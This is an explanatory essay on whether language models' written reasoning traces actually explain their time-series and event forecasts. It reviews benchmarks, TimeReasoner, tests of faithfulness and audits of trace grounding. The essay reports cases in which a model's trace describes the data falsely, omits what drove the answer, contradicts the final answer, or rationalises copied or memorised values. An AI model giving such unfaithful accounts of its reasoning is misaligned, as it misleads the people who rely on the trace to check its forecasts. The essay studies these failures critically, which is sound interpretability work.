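# Reasoning traces in language model forecasts: what they explain and what they reveal about the computation

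## Forecasts by language models and the reasoning written before them

Time series forecasting means estimating the future values of a quantity, such as a shop's quarterly sales or the hourly load on a power grid, from its past values. For decades forecasters used statistical models, and later neural networks built for numerical data. Since about 2023 researchers have also tried large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People also ask these models for the probability of an event, such as a central bank cutting its interest rate by June.

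Most current language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace. Before a forecast, the trace tends to read like an analyst's notes, for example "Sales peak every spring, and the level has crept up since last year, so next spring should be slightly higher." Many papers present the trace as an explanation of the forecast, which may or may not be correct in a given case. The way a model produces text allows the trace to shape the forecast, but it also allows the model to produce the forecast directly from the data without using the trace.

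### A worked series and its error measures

A shop's quarterly sales over two years might be 100, 120, 90, 110, 104, 124, 94 and 114. The first year averages 105 and the second 109. In both years, the four quarters are 5 below, 15 above, 15 below and 5 above the year's average. Seasonality is a pattern like this that repeats at a fixed interval. The trend is the longer-term movement of the level, here a rise of 4 from each quarter to the same quarter a year later. A regime change is a lasting change in how the series behaves, such as a jump in level or a new trend. If a rival shop closed and every later quarter came in 50 higher, forecasts based on the old level would be too low.

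Two years of data are not enough to tell whether that rise of 4 is a trend or a single step up between the fourth and fifth quarters, after which sales stay at the new level. A trend gives 108, 128, 98, 118 for the third year, while a step gives 104, 124, 94, 114 again. Both fit the history equally well, so a forecaster has to pick one, and the trace is a natural place to look for that choice.

Suppose the quarterly values for the third year are 108, 128, 98 and 118. The table shows scores for four forecasts of these values. The naive forecast repeats the last known value, and the seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from the same quarter a year earlier.

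| Forecast | Values | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 114, 114, 114, 114 | 10 | 126 | 2.5 |
| Flat, at the average of the history | 107, 107, 107, 107 | 10.5 | 161 | 2.625 |
| Seasonal-naive | 104, 124, 94, 114 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Seasonal-naive plus the yearly rise of 4 | 108, 128, 98, 118 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of the misses, so large misses dominate. For the flat forecast, the second quarter alone contributes 441 of the 644 total squared error. MSE also depends on the units, so it is useless for comparing forecasts of shop sales with forecasts of air pollution. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), for which lower scores are better, avoids this problem by dividing the average absolute miss by the average miss that a naive rule would have made on the history. The seasonal-naive rule would have missed every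 quarter of the second year by 4, so the divisor is 4 and the flat forecast scores 10.5/4 = 2.625.

Papers differ on the divisor, so MASE figures from different papers are often not comparable. If the divisor were the plain naive rule's average miss on this history, about 20.9, the same seasonal-naive forecast would score 0.19 instead of 1.

### How a language model writes a forecast

A language model reads text, including numbers, as tokens, which are short chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much forecasts depend on the way numbers are split into tokens. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-3 split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could produce an entirely different split. The paper's method, LLMTime, put a space between digits and a comma between time steps, so the shop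 series would begin "1 0 0 , 1 2 0 , 9 0". It also dropped decimal points and scaled large values down to save tokens. The added spaces helped only some models. They made forecasts worse with Meta's LLaMA models, which already split numbers into single digits.

From that point on, forecasting is ordinary text generation. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software uses these probabilities to pick one at random, appends it, and repeats. To write 108, the model produces 1, then 0, then 8, and each digit narrows the range in which the number can fall. Because different random picks lead to different continuations, Gruver and colleagues drew around 20 and took the median at each time step, with the spread as a measure of uncertainty. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, with no training on the series in question (hence "zero-shot"), ranked first or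 second on average error in the benchmark collections they were tested on. That ranking is now out of date, but the set-up is still a useful reference point because the models produced their forecasts without writing a reasoning trace first.

Newer systems write out reasoning before they forecast. Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, a prompt with a description of the dataset, the timestamps and typically the last 96 values in their original units. They asked for the next 96 values between answer tags. R1 wrote a reasoning trace first, in roughly three stages. It described the data (intervals, trend, seasonality), compared methods such as a seasonal baseline or an extrapolated trend, and then listed some problems with its own plan. For the shop series, a model working this way might write down the rise of 4,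 propose adding it to last year's values, work out the four sums, and then give the answer.

A model can alternate between reasoning and forecasting instead of writing one trace followed by all the numbers. In one variant, Wang and colleagues had the model forecast part of the series, reflect on it, and continue to the next part within a single response. In another, they ran several rounds and fed each round's forecast back in as if it were historical data. The model then reasons partly from numbers it has already written.

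Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, express the role of the trace in probabilities. Call the series X, the instructions and any background knowledge C, the trace Z and the forecast Y. A model that answers directly draws its forecast from P(Y | X, C). A model that reasons first draws each step of the trace given the earlier steps, X and C, and then draws the forecast from

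P(Y | Z, X, C).

The last expression still includes X because the trace is added to the data in the text that the model conditions on. When the model writes the first digits of the new year, it can draw on its own sentence about adding 4, on the 100 and the 104 in the prompt, or on both. At one extreme, P(Y | Z, X, C) equals P(Y | X, C) whatever Z contains, so the trace has no effect on the forecast. At the other, the forecast always follows the rule stated in the trace, so a trace with a mistaken yearly rise of 10 would yield 114, 134, 104, 124. The factorisation allows both extremes and anything in between. Chang and colleagues caution that their labels for the structure of a trace do not establish that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the forecast.

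Reasoning traces for forecasts are also harder to check than traces for mathematics. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can validate the intermediate steps of a forecast before the outcome is known. A reader can still check a claim about the past, such as last year's sales, immediately.

Unlike a reasoning trace, a post-hoc explanation is written after the forecast, by the same model or another one, so it cannot have changed the numbers. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems from its survey of agents if the language model only explains the forecast afterwards, because the model then makes no forecasting decisions. A trace and a post-hoc explanation can look identical, so someone who sees only the finished report may be unable to tell whether the reasons or the numbers came first.

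### Event forecasts

The shop example calls for a numeric forecast, which predicts the values of a series. An event forecast gives the probability that something will happen. For the same series, an event question could be "Will the shop sell more than 95 in the third quarter of next year?" An event question also needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Xu and colleagues treat both kinds of forecast as the same problem of estimating an unknown outcome from the information available before a cutoff. Event forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

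A reasoning trace plays a different role in the two kinds of forecast. Much of the evidence for an event question comes from news reports, past frequencies and prediction market prices, and many systems search the web for it before they answer. A numeric forecast may contain as many as 96 numbers, but an event forecast is a single probability, so many different arguments could lead to the same 80%. If a model's training text contained the outcome, the model can also "forecast" it from memory, which Xu and colleagues call parametric leakage. Numeric benchmarks built from old public data carry the same risk.

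### Foundation models and hybrids

Many of the forecasting models that compete with language models write no text. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that these time-series foundation models learn from many series and continue a history, much as a language model learns from many texts and continues a prompt. Some are built like language models. Chronos, for example, sorts values into bins and treats each bin as a token. This limits its resolution, since with bins 5 wide, 106 and 108 could be the same token. Others, such as Google's TimesFM, take in short runs of consecutive values, called patches. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that such models matched or beat traditional methods, with the largest gains on strongly seasonal series. In one comparison, three of them had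 errors of just under 4% at 12 steps ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method.

Hybrids pair a language model with a numerical forecaster. The language model may read the news, choose which forecasting tool to run, or revise the tool's output. In CastFlow, a system Xu and colleagues describe, a dedicated forecaster produces the numbers while other components handle planning and reflection. A hybrid's trace could therefore explain well why the language model chose a tool or raised a figure slightly, but omit how the tool calculated that figure.

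An earlier kind of hybrid placed a language model's layers inside a numerical network. The series went in as vectors and a final linear layer produced the forecast, with no written digits and no reasoning trace. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three such systems or replaced it with a small attention or transformer block that had never seen text. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, the simplified versions beat one system in all 26 comparisons, another in 22 and the third in 19. This is strong evidence against that design, which used GPT-2 and LLaMA as components. It has much less bearing on a model that reads the digits, reasons in words and writes the answer.

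### Current accuracy

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give very different results for how well language models forecast series. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), the favourable one, contains 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the model sees how a series responded to past changes in outside drivers and must forecast its response to one further change. The score is skill, the percentage by which a model cuts the error of the naive forecast. (On the shop series, the naive forecast misses by 10 on average and the seasonal-naive forecast by 4, which would be a skill of 60%.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.0%, ahead of the best foundation model, t0-gamma, at 64.5%. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high took Gemini from 58.2% to 70.0% and Claude from 70.3% to 72.5%, but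 these gains don't show which part of the extra text, if any, improved the forecasts.

Claude's skill fell from 84.8% to 50.3% when the drivers took values outside their range in the history. When five drivers did so at once, its skill was 19%, below t0-gamma's 27%. Claude also needed about 270 seconds per series at high effort, while t0-gamma needed 0.05 seconds.

*Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasters on 14 datasets that come with news, events and other context. It reports errors as MASE, scaled so that the seasonal-naive forecast over the same test period scores exactly 1. Foundation models took the top six places, led by Chronos-2 at 0.734. Two general-purpose language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B, scored 8.5 and 9.95, worse than a forecast of zero at every step (4.6). Errors this large suggest that the outputs went badly wrong,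 not that the models were slightly weak at extrapolating. A hybrid in which Qwen revised Chronos-2's forecasts did better than the language models alone, but the revisions did not reliably help. They reduced the error by 6% on a set of US stocks and increased it by 10% on a transport dataset and 12% on retail sales.

Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the models each group tested. Qwen and Gemma are small open models, and Chen and colleagues ran no frontier system. The tasks also differ, since the simulated series follow clean rules that a careful reasoner could work out from the prompt. The best language models can now compete with specialised forecasters, at least where known factors drive the series, but this doesn't show that any chatbot can do so when given a column of numbers.

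The best AI systems are close to the best people at forecasting events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and it is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, as of July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on its benchmark from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation.

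ForecastBench mixes questions generated from time series with questions taken from prediction platforms, and it gives forecasters the current market price for the platform questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the entrants with that price as of August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On these questions, a system that copied the price and wrote a thoughtful argument for it would score about as well as the best system that used its argument to reach a forecast.

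## The argument that visible reasoning explains a forecast

Since a forecast's score cannot show whether the model used its stated reasons, researchers who build forecasters that reason in words usually argue that the reasoning explains the forecast because it is visible. The model writes its reasons before any number, so a reader can check them and object to them.

Wang, Tan and colleagues make one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis* (2025). They accept the finding by Tan and colleagues that simple networks can match or beat language models on purely numerical data, and conclude that researchers have been using the wrong ability of language models. A language model can read about a new carbon tax, which is information a purely numerical method doesn't receive, and write out how the tax should affect the series. The benefit should be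 largest at a regime change, when extrapolating from the past fails. For example, a grid operator who sees demand jump needs to know whether the cause is a passing heatwave or a lasting change in industrial activity, because the cause affects how much reserve capacity to schedule. A trace can include the cause the model assumed, which the operator couldn't learn from the forecast alone.

Chang and colleagues make a more modest claim, that people can inspect written steps and that later steps can revise earlier ones. They give the example of a monitoring system that detects a sudden drop in a series. A model that answers directly reports a system failure, while one that checks several possible causes with outside tools may find that a scheduled task explains the drop. The second model's steps also show which evidence it consulted.

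Other papers make the claim for particular systems. In *REATS* (2026), a language model summarises a series, matches its patterns to the strengths of several numerical forecasters, looks at similar past cases and then divides weight among the forecasters. For a weather series with a downward trend and little noise, the model's trace included a recommendation to rely heavily on a forecaster called PDF and moderately on another called CARD, and the weights were 56% and 32%. The paper calls such decisions "transparent and auditable". *TFRBench* (2026) promises "a transparent narrative that builds trust", and *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims explainability for Time-R1, a model trained to reason before it forecasts.

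### TimeReasoner

The study of DeepSeek-R1 by Wang and colleagues examines both the forecasts and the traces, so it is a good place to look for evidence behind such claims. Their system, TimeReasoner, prompts an existing model without training it on forecasting. In the tests, the model usually predicted 96 future values from 96 past ones. It predicted 36 from 36 for stock prices, and 200 from 300 for VitalDB, a series of medical measurements.

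The study compares three ways of organising the reasoning. In the one-shot strategy, the model reasons once and then writes the whole forecast. The decoupled strategy alternates between reasoning and forecasting in four steps within one response. The roll-out strategy alternates over several rounds, adding earlier forecasts to the history. On two datasets, roll-out was the most accurate at 48 and 96 steps ahead, but its errors grew faster, and the decoupled strategy overtook it at 144 and 192. Roll-out also makes a trace harder to interpret. In a later round, a sentence about "the recent upward trend" may correctly describe the history in the prompt but refer to the model's own earlier forecasts.

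TimeReasoner had the lowest mean squared error on five of the ten datasets, compared with neural networks trained on each dataset, other methods based on language models, and foundation models. On ETTh1, an hourly electricity dataset, its error was 5.4, compared with 6.8 for the best competitor. It did poorly on VitalDB, where its error was 79.5, compared with 50.3 for Chronos. The results are respectable for a model with no training on the task, but the paper calls them "outstanding", which is too strong for a system that other methods beat on half the datasets.

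LLMTime, which writes no trace, had a higher squared error than TimeReasoner on all ten datasets. But LLMTime also works without the timestamps and description of the data that TimeReasoner's prompt includes. When Wang and colleagues removed only the timestamps from that prompt, TimeReasoner's error on ETTh1 rose from 5.4 to 25.3, well above LLMTime's 10.6. Removing the description raised it to 7.9. None of these experiments altered the trace while keeping the prompt fixed, so they can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the inputs.

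The evidence about the traces themselves is mostly descriptive. Wang and colleagues illustrate the three stages of R1's reasoning with one case. The trace covers the trend and seasonality, a check for anomalies in recent values, and a plan to combine comparable past periods while keeping the forecast continuous with the last observations. A plot shows that the forecast preserved the season and the trend, and Wang and colleagues take this as a demonstration of step-by-step reasoning like a human expert's. The forecast fits the plan, but a model could also have preserved the season without using the plan, by repeating an earlier stretch of the data. Wang and colleagues list "Copy-Paste Repeat" as one of four recurring failures, along with flattened peaks, peaks at the wrong time and nearly constant forecasts.

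Wang and colleagues also sorted the forecasts for two datasets into ten groups by trace length. The longest traces were disproportionately common among the forecasts with the largest errors. They suggest that overlong reasoning brings in irrelevant details or drifts from the important signals, but a difficult series could also cause both the long trace and the large error. The study does not establish a link between trace length and the stationarity of the series (roughly, whether its average and spread stay the same over time), so a long trace is not evidence that the model has detected unstable data.

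The same prompt can also lead to different forecasts. In 50 runs on a single ETTh1 input, the forecasts varied widely. A trace can therefore explain at most the forecast from its own run.

### The argument by premises

The claim that a trace explains a forecast combines several claims that need different evidence. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The trace names features of the series and a plan for forecasting it.
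2. Its statements about the series are true.
3. The forecast agrees with the plan.
4. The forecast depends on what the trace says.
5. The trace names what mattered to the forecast.
6. So a reader of the trace knows why the model forecast these numbers.

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish, since anyone can read the trace. The other four premises each require a separate property.

Grounding, the property in premise 2, means that what the trace says about the data the model was given is true. In the original shop series, "every quarter of the second year was 4 above the same quarter of the first" is grounded, but "sales rose every quarter" is not, because sales fell from 120 to 90. Even a grounded trace can leave open whether the rise of 4 is a trend or a single step.

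Premise 3 requires consistency, which means that the forecast agrees with the trace. If the plan in the trace is to add 4 to last year's values, the only consistent forecast is 108, 128, 98, 118. Many forecasts are consistent with a trace that contains only the prediction "slightly higher sales next spring", so a reader learns very little from that consistency.

Causal dependence, in premise 4, means that changing the content of the trace changes the forecast in the way the new content implies. If replacing the trace with gibberish changes the forecast, the model has reacted to the text but may never have used the stated rule. A better test changes the yearly rise in the trace from 4 to 10, leaves the data unchanged, and measures how far the first quarter's forecast moves from 108 towards 114.

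In premise 5, disclosure means that the trace names the inputs and memories that influenced the forecast. TimeReasoner's prompts name well-known public datasets, so R1 might have seen some of the future values during training. If R1 recalled those values but wrote only about seasonality, its trace would not meet the disclosure requirement, even if the forecast matched the plan perfectly.

The TimeReasoner study supports premise 1 directly and offers an example for premises 2 and 3, but it does not test premises 4 and 5. This gap also matters in practice. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5-Thinking forecast less accurately than R1, which they attribute to its tendency to fall back on simple rules such as linear extrapolation. They suggest prompts that make the model examine the data first. Such a prompt could help by changing the written reasoning if the model's forecasts depend on it.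 Otherwise, the prompt may produce a trace that looks more careful without improving the forecasts.

### Faithful and plausible traces

A faithful trace reflects what produced the forecast. The forecast must causally depend on the trace, and the trace must disclose what influenced the forecast. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets similar conditions for reasoning traces in general, including causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness, but it does not require a sentence for every internal operation. That seems sensible for forecasts too, since no useful trace could list every calculation behind 96 numbers.

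Plausibility is how well the trace convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unrelated to how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The grid operator is in a similar position when a trace attributes a jump in demand to industry but the model only extrapolated from the last few values.

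Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They see the same flaw in comparing the explanation with a correct answer, since this rewards the model for giving the reasons a person would give. So if a panel of analysts finds a trace sensible, or finds that it matches their own notes, that doesn't show that the trace explains the forecast.

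Even if a trace helps users make better decisions, it may not explain the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right answers, although the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Similarly, users of TimeReasoner might make better decisions by distrusting forecasts with very long traces, without learning anything about how the model produced them.

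A defender of visible reasoning could reply that all this applies to explanations written after the fact, whereas a trace comes before the forecast and is part of the process that produces it. *TFRBench* relies on this idea when it aligns its traces with "inherent interpretability", a term for models that people can understand by design. The order does make it possible for the forecast to depend causally on the trace, as it never could on a post-hoc explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs its own test. They cite attention weights, which show how strongly a network weighs each part of its input. Researchers had presented these as built-in explanations before later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Unlike the rules a person reads in a small decision tree, which are the calculation itself, a reasoning trace is text that a much larger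 calculation may or may not use.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against requiring an explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies and will depart from the model's process in some cases. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A forecaster's traces might be fairly faithful for steady retail sales and much less so for exchange rates. The result can also depend on the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

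### Hard cases at a regime change

Suppose a rival shop closed at the end of the first year, which added 30 to sales in every quarter of the second. Sales over the two years are now 100, 120, 90, 110, 134, 154, 124 and 144. Each quarter of the second year is 34 above the same quarter of the first, and the seasonal pattern is unchanged. The forecast for the third year depends on how much of the 34 the model treats as growth that will recur.

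| Process | Forecast for the third year |
|---|---|
| Trend of 34 a year | 168, 188, 158, 178 |
| One-off shift of 30 plus a trend of 4 a year | 138, 158, 128, 148 |
| Level shift of 34 with no trend | 134, 154, 124, 144 |
| Copying the last four values | 134, 154, 124, 144 |

The first case is a model that misreads the data. It writes in its trace that sales are rising by 44 a year, and it forecasts 178, 198, 168, 188. The trace is not grounded. But if correcting 44 to 34 in the trace lowers the forecast to 168, 188, 158, 178, and nothing else influenced the numbers, then the trace is faithful and shows the owner exactly what went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that explanations must cover wrong predictions as well as right ones, and here a true description of the series would have been a worse explanation. The conclusion about why the model forecast these numbers therefore doesn't strictly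 depend on premise 2. Grounding matters for whether the owner should believe the forecast.

Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose the prompt mentions the rival's closure, but the model writes in its trace only that sales have moved to a new level and will stay there. It forecasts 134, 154, 124, 144. Without the note, it would have written about a trend and forecast 168, 188, 158, 178. The note changed the forecast by changing the trace, so the forecast depends on the trace even though the note does not appear in it.

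This trace would fail many tests of faithfulness, which insert a hint into a language model's prompt and check whether the trace mentions it when the hint changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their experiments on multi-step reasoning questions, many traces that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. They also found that a hint the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the trace. These findings are a good reason to test separately whether a trace affects the answer and whether it discloses what the answer relied on. But the omission still matters, because if the rival reopens, the shop owner can't tell from the trace that the forecast relied on its closure.

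Copying is the hardest case for the argument. A trace might read, "Sales were 34 higher in every quarter than a year before. This looks like a one-time jump, so next year should match this year," followed by the forecast 134, 154, 124, 144. A model that copied the last four values without using the trace would give the same numbers, so readers cannot tell from the output which process produced it, even though the description is true, the forecast agrees with it, and most readers would find the reasoning convincing.

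Testing the model on more series may help. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. One forecast for the shop is too little to support that assumption. Suppose the figures for a third year are 168, 188, 158, 178. A model that weighs the evidence should now favour a trend and forecast 202, 222, 192, 212, while a copier would repeat the third year's figures. But a model may reason about one series and copy another, so its behaviour on the longer history does not prove what it did on the shorter one. And a model that always assumes a level shift with no trend would match the copier on every series.

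Editing the trace is a more direct test. The tester keeps the original two years of data but changes the sentence about a one-time jump to "Sales are rising by 34 a year." The forecast stays at 134, 154, 124, 144 if the model ignores its trace and changes to 168, 188, 158, 178 if the model uses it. A changed forecast shows that the trace can affect the answer, but not that the original reasoning did, because the model might have written 134, 154, 124, 144 without any trace.

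## Whether the trace describes the data correctly

Grounding is the easiest of the four properties to check, because anyone who has the series can compare it with the statements in the trace. Most of the evidence comes from time-series question answering, in which a model answers a question about a series. The question may ask for a forecast, and the model often writes out its reasoning first.

### Correct answers without the series

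Early studies scored only the answers, but a correct answer turned out to be weak evidence that a model had used the data. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 8,700 scenarios, code to generate a series for each, and four-option questions about how a series would differ if its scenario changed. With the series deleted from the prompt, the models still answered 78% to 92% of these questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so general knowledge about the scenario was usually enough to answer.

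Merrill and colleagues then had GPT-4 write harder questions about the differences between two series, and discarded almost half of them because GPT-3.5 could answer them without seeing either series. On the rest, Meta's LLaMA models did no better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the data and 51.3% without, while data scientists looking at plots scored 67%. GPT-4 had written the questions, which may have inflated both its scores. Some later models also score below the data scientists. *TS-Agent* (2025) reports 43% for GPT-4o and, for Gemini 2.5, 44% when given the numbers and 48% when given plots.

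Benchmark designers now check whether models can answer the questions without seeing the data. On *QuAnTS* (2025), for example, a language model that saw only the questions scored close to random guessing.

### Six changes to the numbers

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, changed the numbers in six ways while keeping each question fixed. They tested four language models that other groups had specialised for time series. TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA read the values as text, ChatTS passes them through a separate encoder, and TimeOmni-VL reads them from an image. The 2,600 test items come from public benchmarks and cover six tasks: forecasting, detecting anomalies, recognising patterns such as trend or periodicity, comparing series, diagnosing causes and choosing an action.

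The table shows each change applied to the shop series and gives TimeOmni-1's results on two of the tasks. Chen and colleagues scored every response against the correct answer for the original series.

| Condition | What the model would see for the shop | Forecasting error (MASE) | Pattern recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 90, 110, 104, 124, 94, 114 | 1.739 | 60.5% |
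| Shuffle | 94, 120, 104, 100, 114, 90, 124, 110 | 1.929 | 47.7% |
| Flat | 107, eight times | 1.321 | 26.0% |
| Noise | Random values with the same mean and spread | 2.060 | 44.1% |
| Swap | A comparable series from another item | 26.848 | 52.0% |
| Zero | 0, eight times | 7.235 | 25.5% |
| Answer-only | No series | 17.418 | 52.8% |

TimeOmni-1 forecast best when its input was a flat line, with every trend and seasonal pattern removed. The only useful information left was the average level, and the model mostly forecast values near it. Chen and colleagues measured each forecast's distance from a constant forecast at the mean of the original history, and found that flattening the history reduced this distance for nearly all the forecasts.

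A constant forecast avoids the large errors that come from putting a trend or a peak in the wrong place. Suppose a model finds the shop's seasonal pattern but places it a quarter too early, forecasting 128, 98, 118, 108 when the true values are 108, 128, 98, 118. Its average error is 20, for a MASE of 5, compared with 2.625 for the flat forecast of 107. Flattening the history would nearly halve this model's error by removing the pattern it misplaces.

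The flattened series contained less information, so the lower error doesn't show that TimeOmni-1 used the data better. If anything, it suggests that TimeOmni-1's attempts to follow the ups and downs often made its forecasts worse. Flattening also lowered the average error of Time-MQA, from 2.258 to 2.106, and of TimeOmni-VL, from 2.650 to 2.604, although more of TimeOmni-VL's forecasts got worse than improved. ChatTS produced no forecasts that could be scored.

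All three forecasting systems depended on the level of the series. Their errors rose more than tenfold when another item's series replaced the right one. The order of the values mattered much less, at least for average accuracy. Shuffling raised TimeOmni-1's error by 11% and Time-MQA's by only about 1%, which suggests that neither system made good use of trend and seasonality.

Similar scores can hide large changes in individual responses. ChatTS recognised patterns almost as well without the series (59.2%) as with it (59.9%), much like GPT-4 on the two-series questions. But 30.5% of its answers changed when the series was removed, and the changes from right to wrong roughly cancelled those from wrong to right, so the series affected the answers without making them more accurate. In anomaly detection without the series, ChatTS called every item anomalous and the other three systems called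 every item normal. Their accuracies of 54.4% and 45.6% reflect only how common each kind of item was.

Some apparent errors were correct responses to the new numbers. For example, if flattening turns two series into constants, neither has the larger range. Chen and colleagues recomputed the answers to comparison questions wherever the altered series determined them exactly, which raised TimeOmni-1's accuracy on those questions from 41.6% to 72.8%. Much of the increase came from easy cases. When the correct answer changed, TimeOmni-1 gave the new one 94% of the time after flattening but only 63% after a swap with another real series.

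### An audit of the traces

A system's answer can depend on the numbers in a series even when its trace describes them wrongly. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check the traces that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL generated for the unaltered series. It split each trace into individual claims about the series, such as the position of a peak, and labelled each claim as supported by the numbers, contradicted by them or impossible to verify. It was not shown the correct answer to the question.

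The numbers supported 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest includes claims that the judge could not verify as well as false ones. TimeOmni-1 did worse on forecasting and comparison questions than on anomaly detection, which was TimeOmni-VL's weakest task.

The judge also applied three tests to each trace as a whole.

| Test | TimeOmni-1 passes | TimeOmni-VL passes |
|---|---|---|
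| Grounding: the data support the stated premises | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Valid inference: the key steps follow from the premises, true or not | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Agreement: the trace's conclusion matches the final answer, right or wrong | 64.0% | 92.2% |

TimeOmni-VL's answer nearly always matched the conclusion of its trace, but the reasoning in the trace was sound in only about a third of cases. A reader who checked only whether the two matched would have missed most of the unsound reasoning.

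Checking the figures would not have caught every error either. In one item, TimeOmni-1 had to identify which of two series had the larger amplitude, defined as the maximum minus the minimum. Its trace correctly gave series A a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 15, for an amplitude of 14, and series B a minimum of 0.57 and a maximum of 7.86, for an amplitude of 7.29. The trace then ranked 7.29 above 14, and the model answered B. This is consistent with a mistake in the comparison, but also with the model already being likely to answer B before it calculated either amplitude.

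Another item asked for the approximate height of a series' recurring peaks. TimeOmni-1 reported a peak of 3.2724 at position 72, but the value there was 0.2344 and the peak was at position 100. In its trace, the model settled on option A, which was correct, but it then answered B.

### How far to trust the audit

The results depend heavily on the judge, so Chen and colleagues compared its labels with those of a human annotator who did not know the judge's labels, the correct answers or which system had written each trace. The two agreed on 95.8% of 240 claims. On 100 whole traces, they agreed 98% of the time on grounding, 89% on valid inference and 94% on the match with the final answer. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, though checking extracted claims cannot detect any that the judge missed.

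Weaker judges would not have been good enough. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, generated 500 artificial series and used templates to write three explanations of each: one correct, one with the right pattern but numbers off by up to 15%, and one wrong. Six models then labelled single explanations, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Qwen-3 8B scored 72% and Gemma-4 31B 67%, but Claude 3 Haiku scored only 35% and LLaMA-3.1 8B 29%. Because two of the six models were close to chance, Sivalingam and colleagues are too generous in concluding that language models can judge explanations reliably. Their templates also made the wrong explanations wordy and hedged, so a judge could have rejected some of them on style alone.

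The same models did worse at writing explanations. A human annotator marked only 13% to 38% of their explanations as fully correct. Part of this gap comes from the task, since judging means choosing among three labels, while writing requires finding the pattern and calculating the numbers. The marking was also strict. In an explanation of a change in volatility, Qwen correctly wrote that the swings had become smaller, but it put the change at step 34 instead of step 45 and gave no standard deviations, and the annotator marked the explanation incorrect.

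Checking the claims with code written by a model may not be more reliable. For descriptions of charts, *ChartFI* (2026) found that a model's direct judgement beat such code. Some of the code confirmed a cluster of points by checking only that a single point fell in the right region.

A judge's scores also depend on its instructions and the data it receives. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which presents a different system from TimeOmni-1, one judge compares traces with reference reasoning but ignores exact times and index numbers. A trace that put a peak at the wrong position could therefore still score well. *TFRBench* gives its judge the actual future values, so the judge may mark down a reasonable reading of the history because later values differed from what it suggested.

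The whole-trace figures of 2.1% and 11.2% are hard to interpret because longer traces have more chances to fail. Suppose one unsupported claim is enough to fail a trace. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of being supported, a trace with five claims would pass only 3% of the time. Even at 95% per claim, a trace with 20 claims would pass 36% of the time. The 2.1% figure therefore adds little to the finding that about half of the claims were supported, and TimeOmni-VL's higher pass rate may only mean that its traces contained fewer claims.

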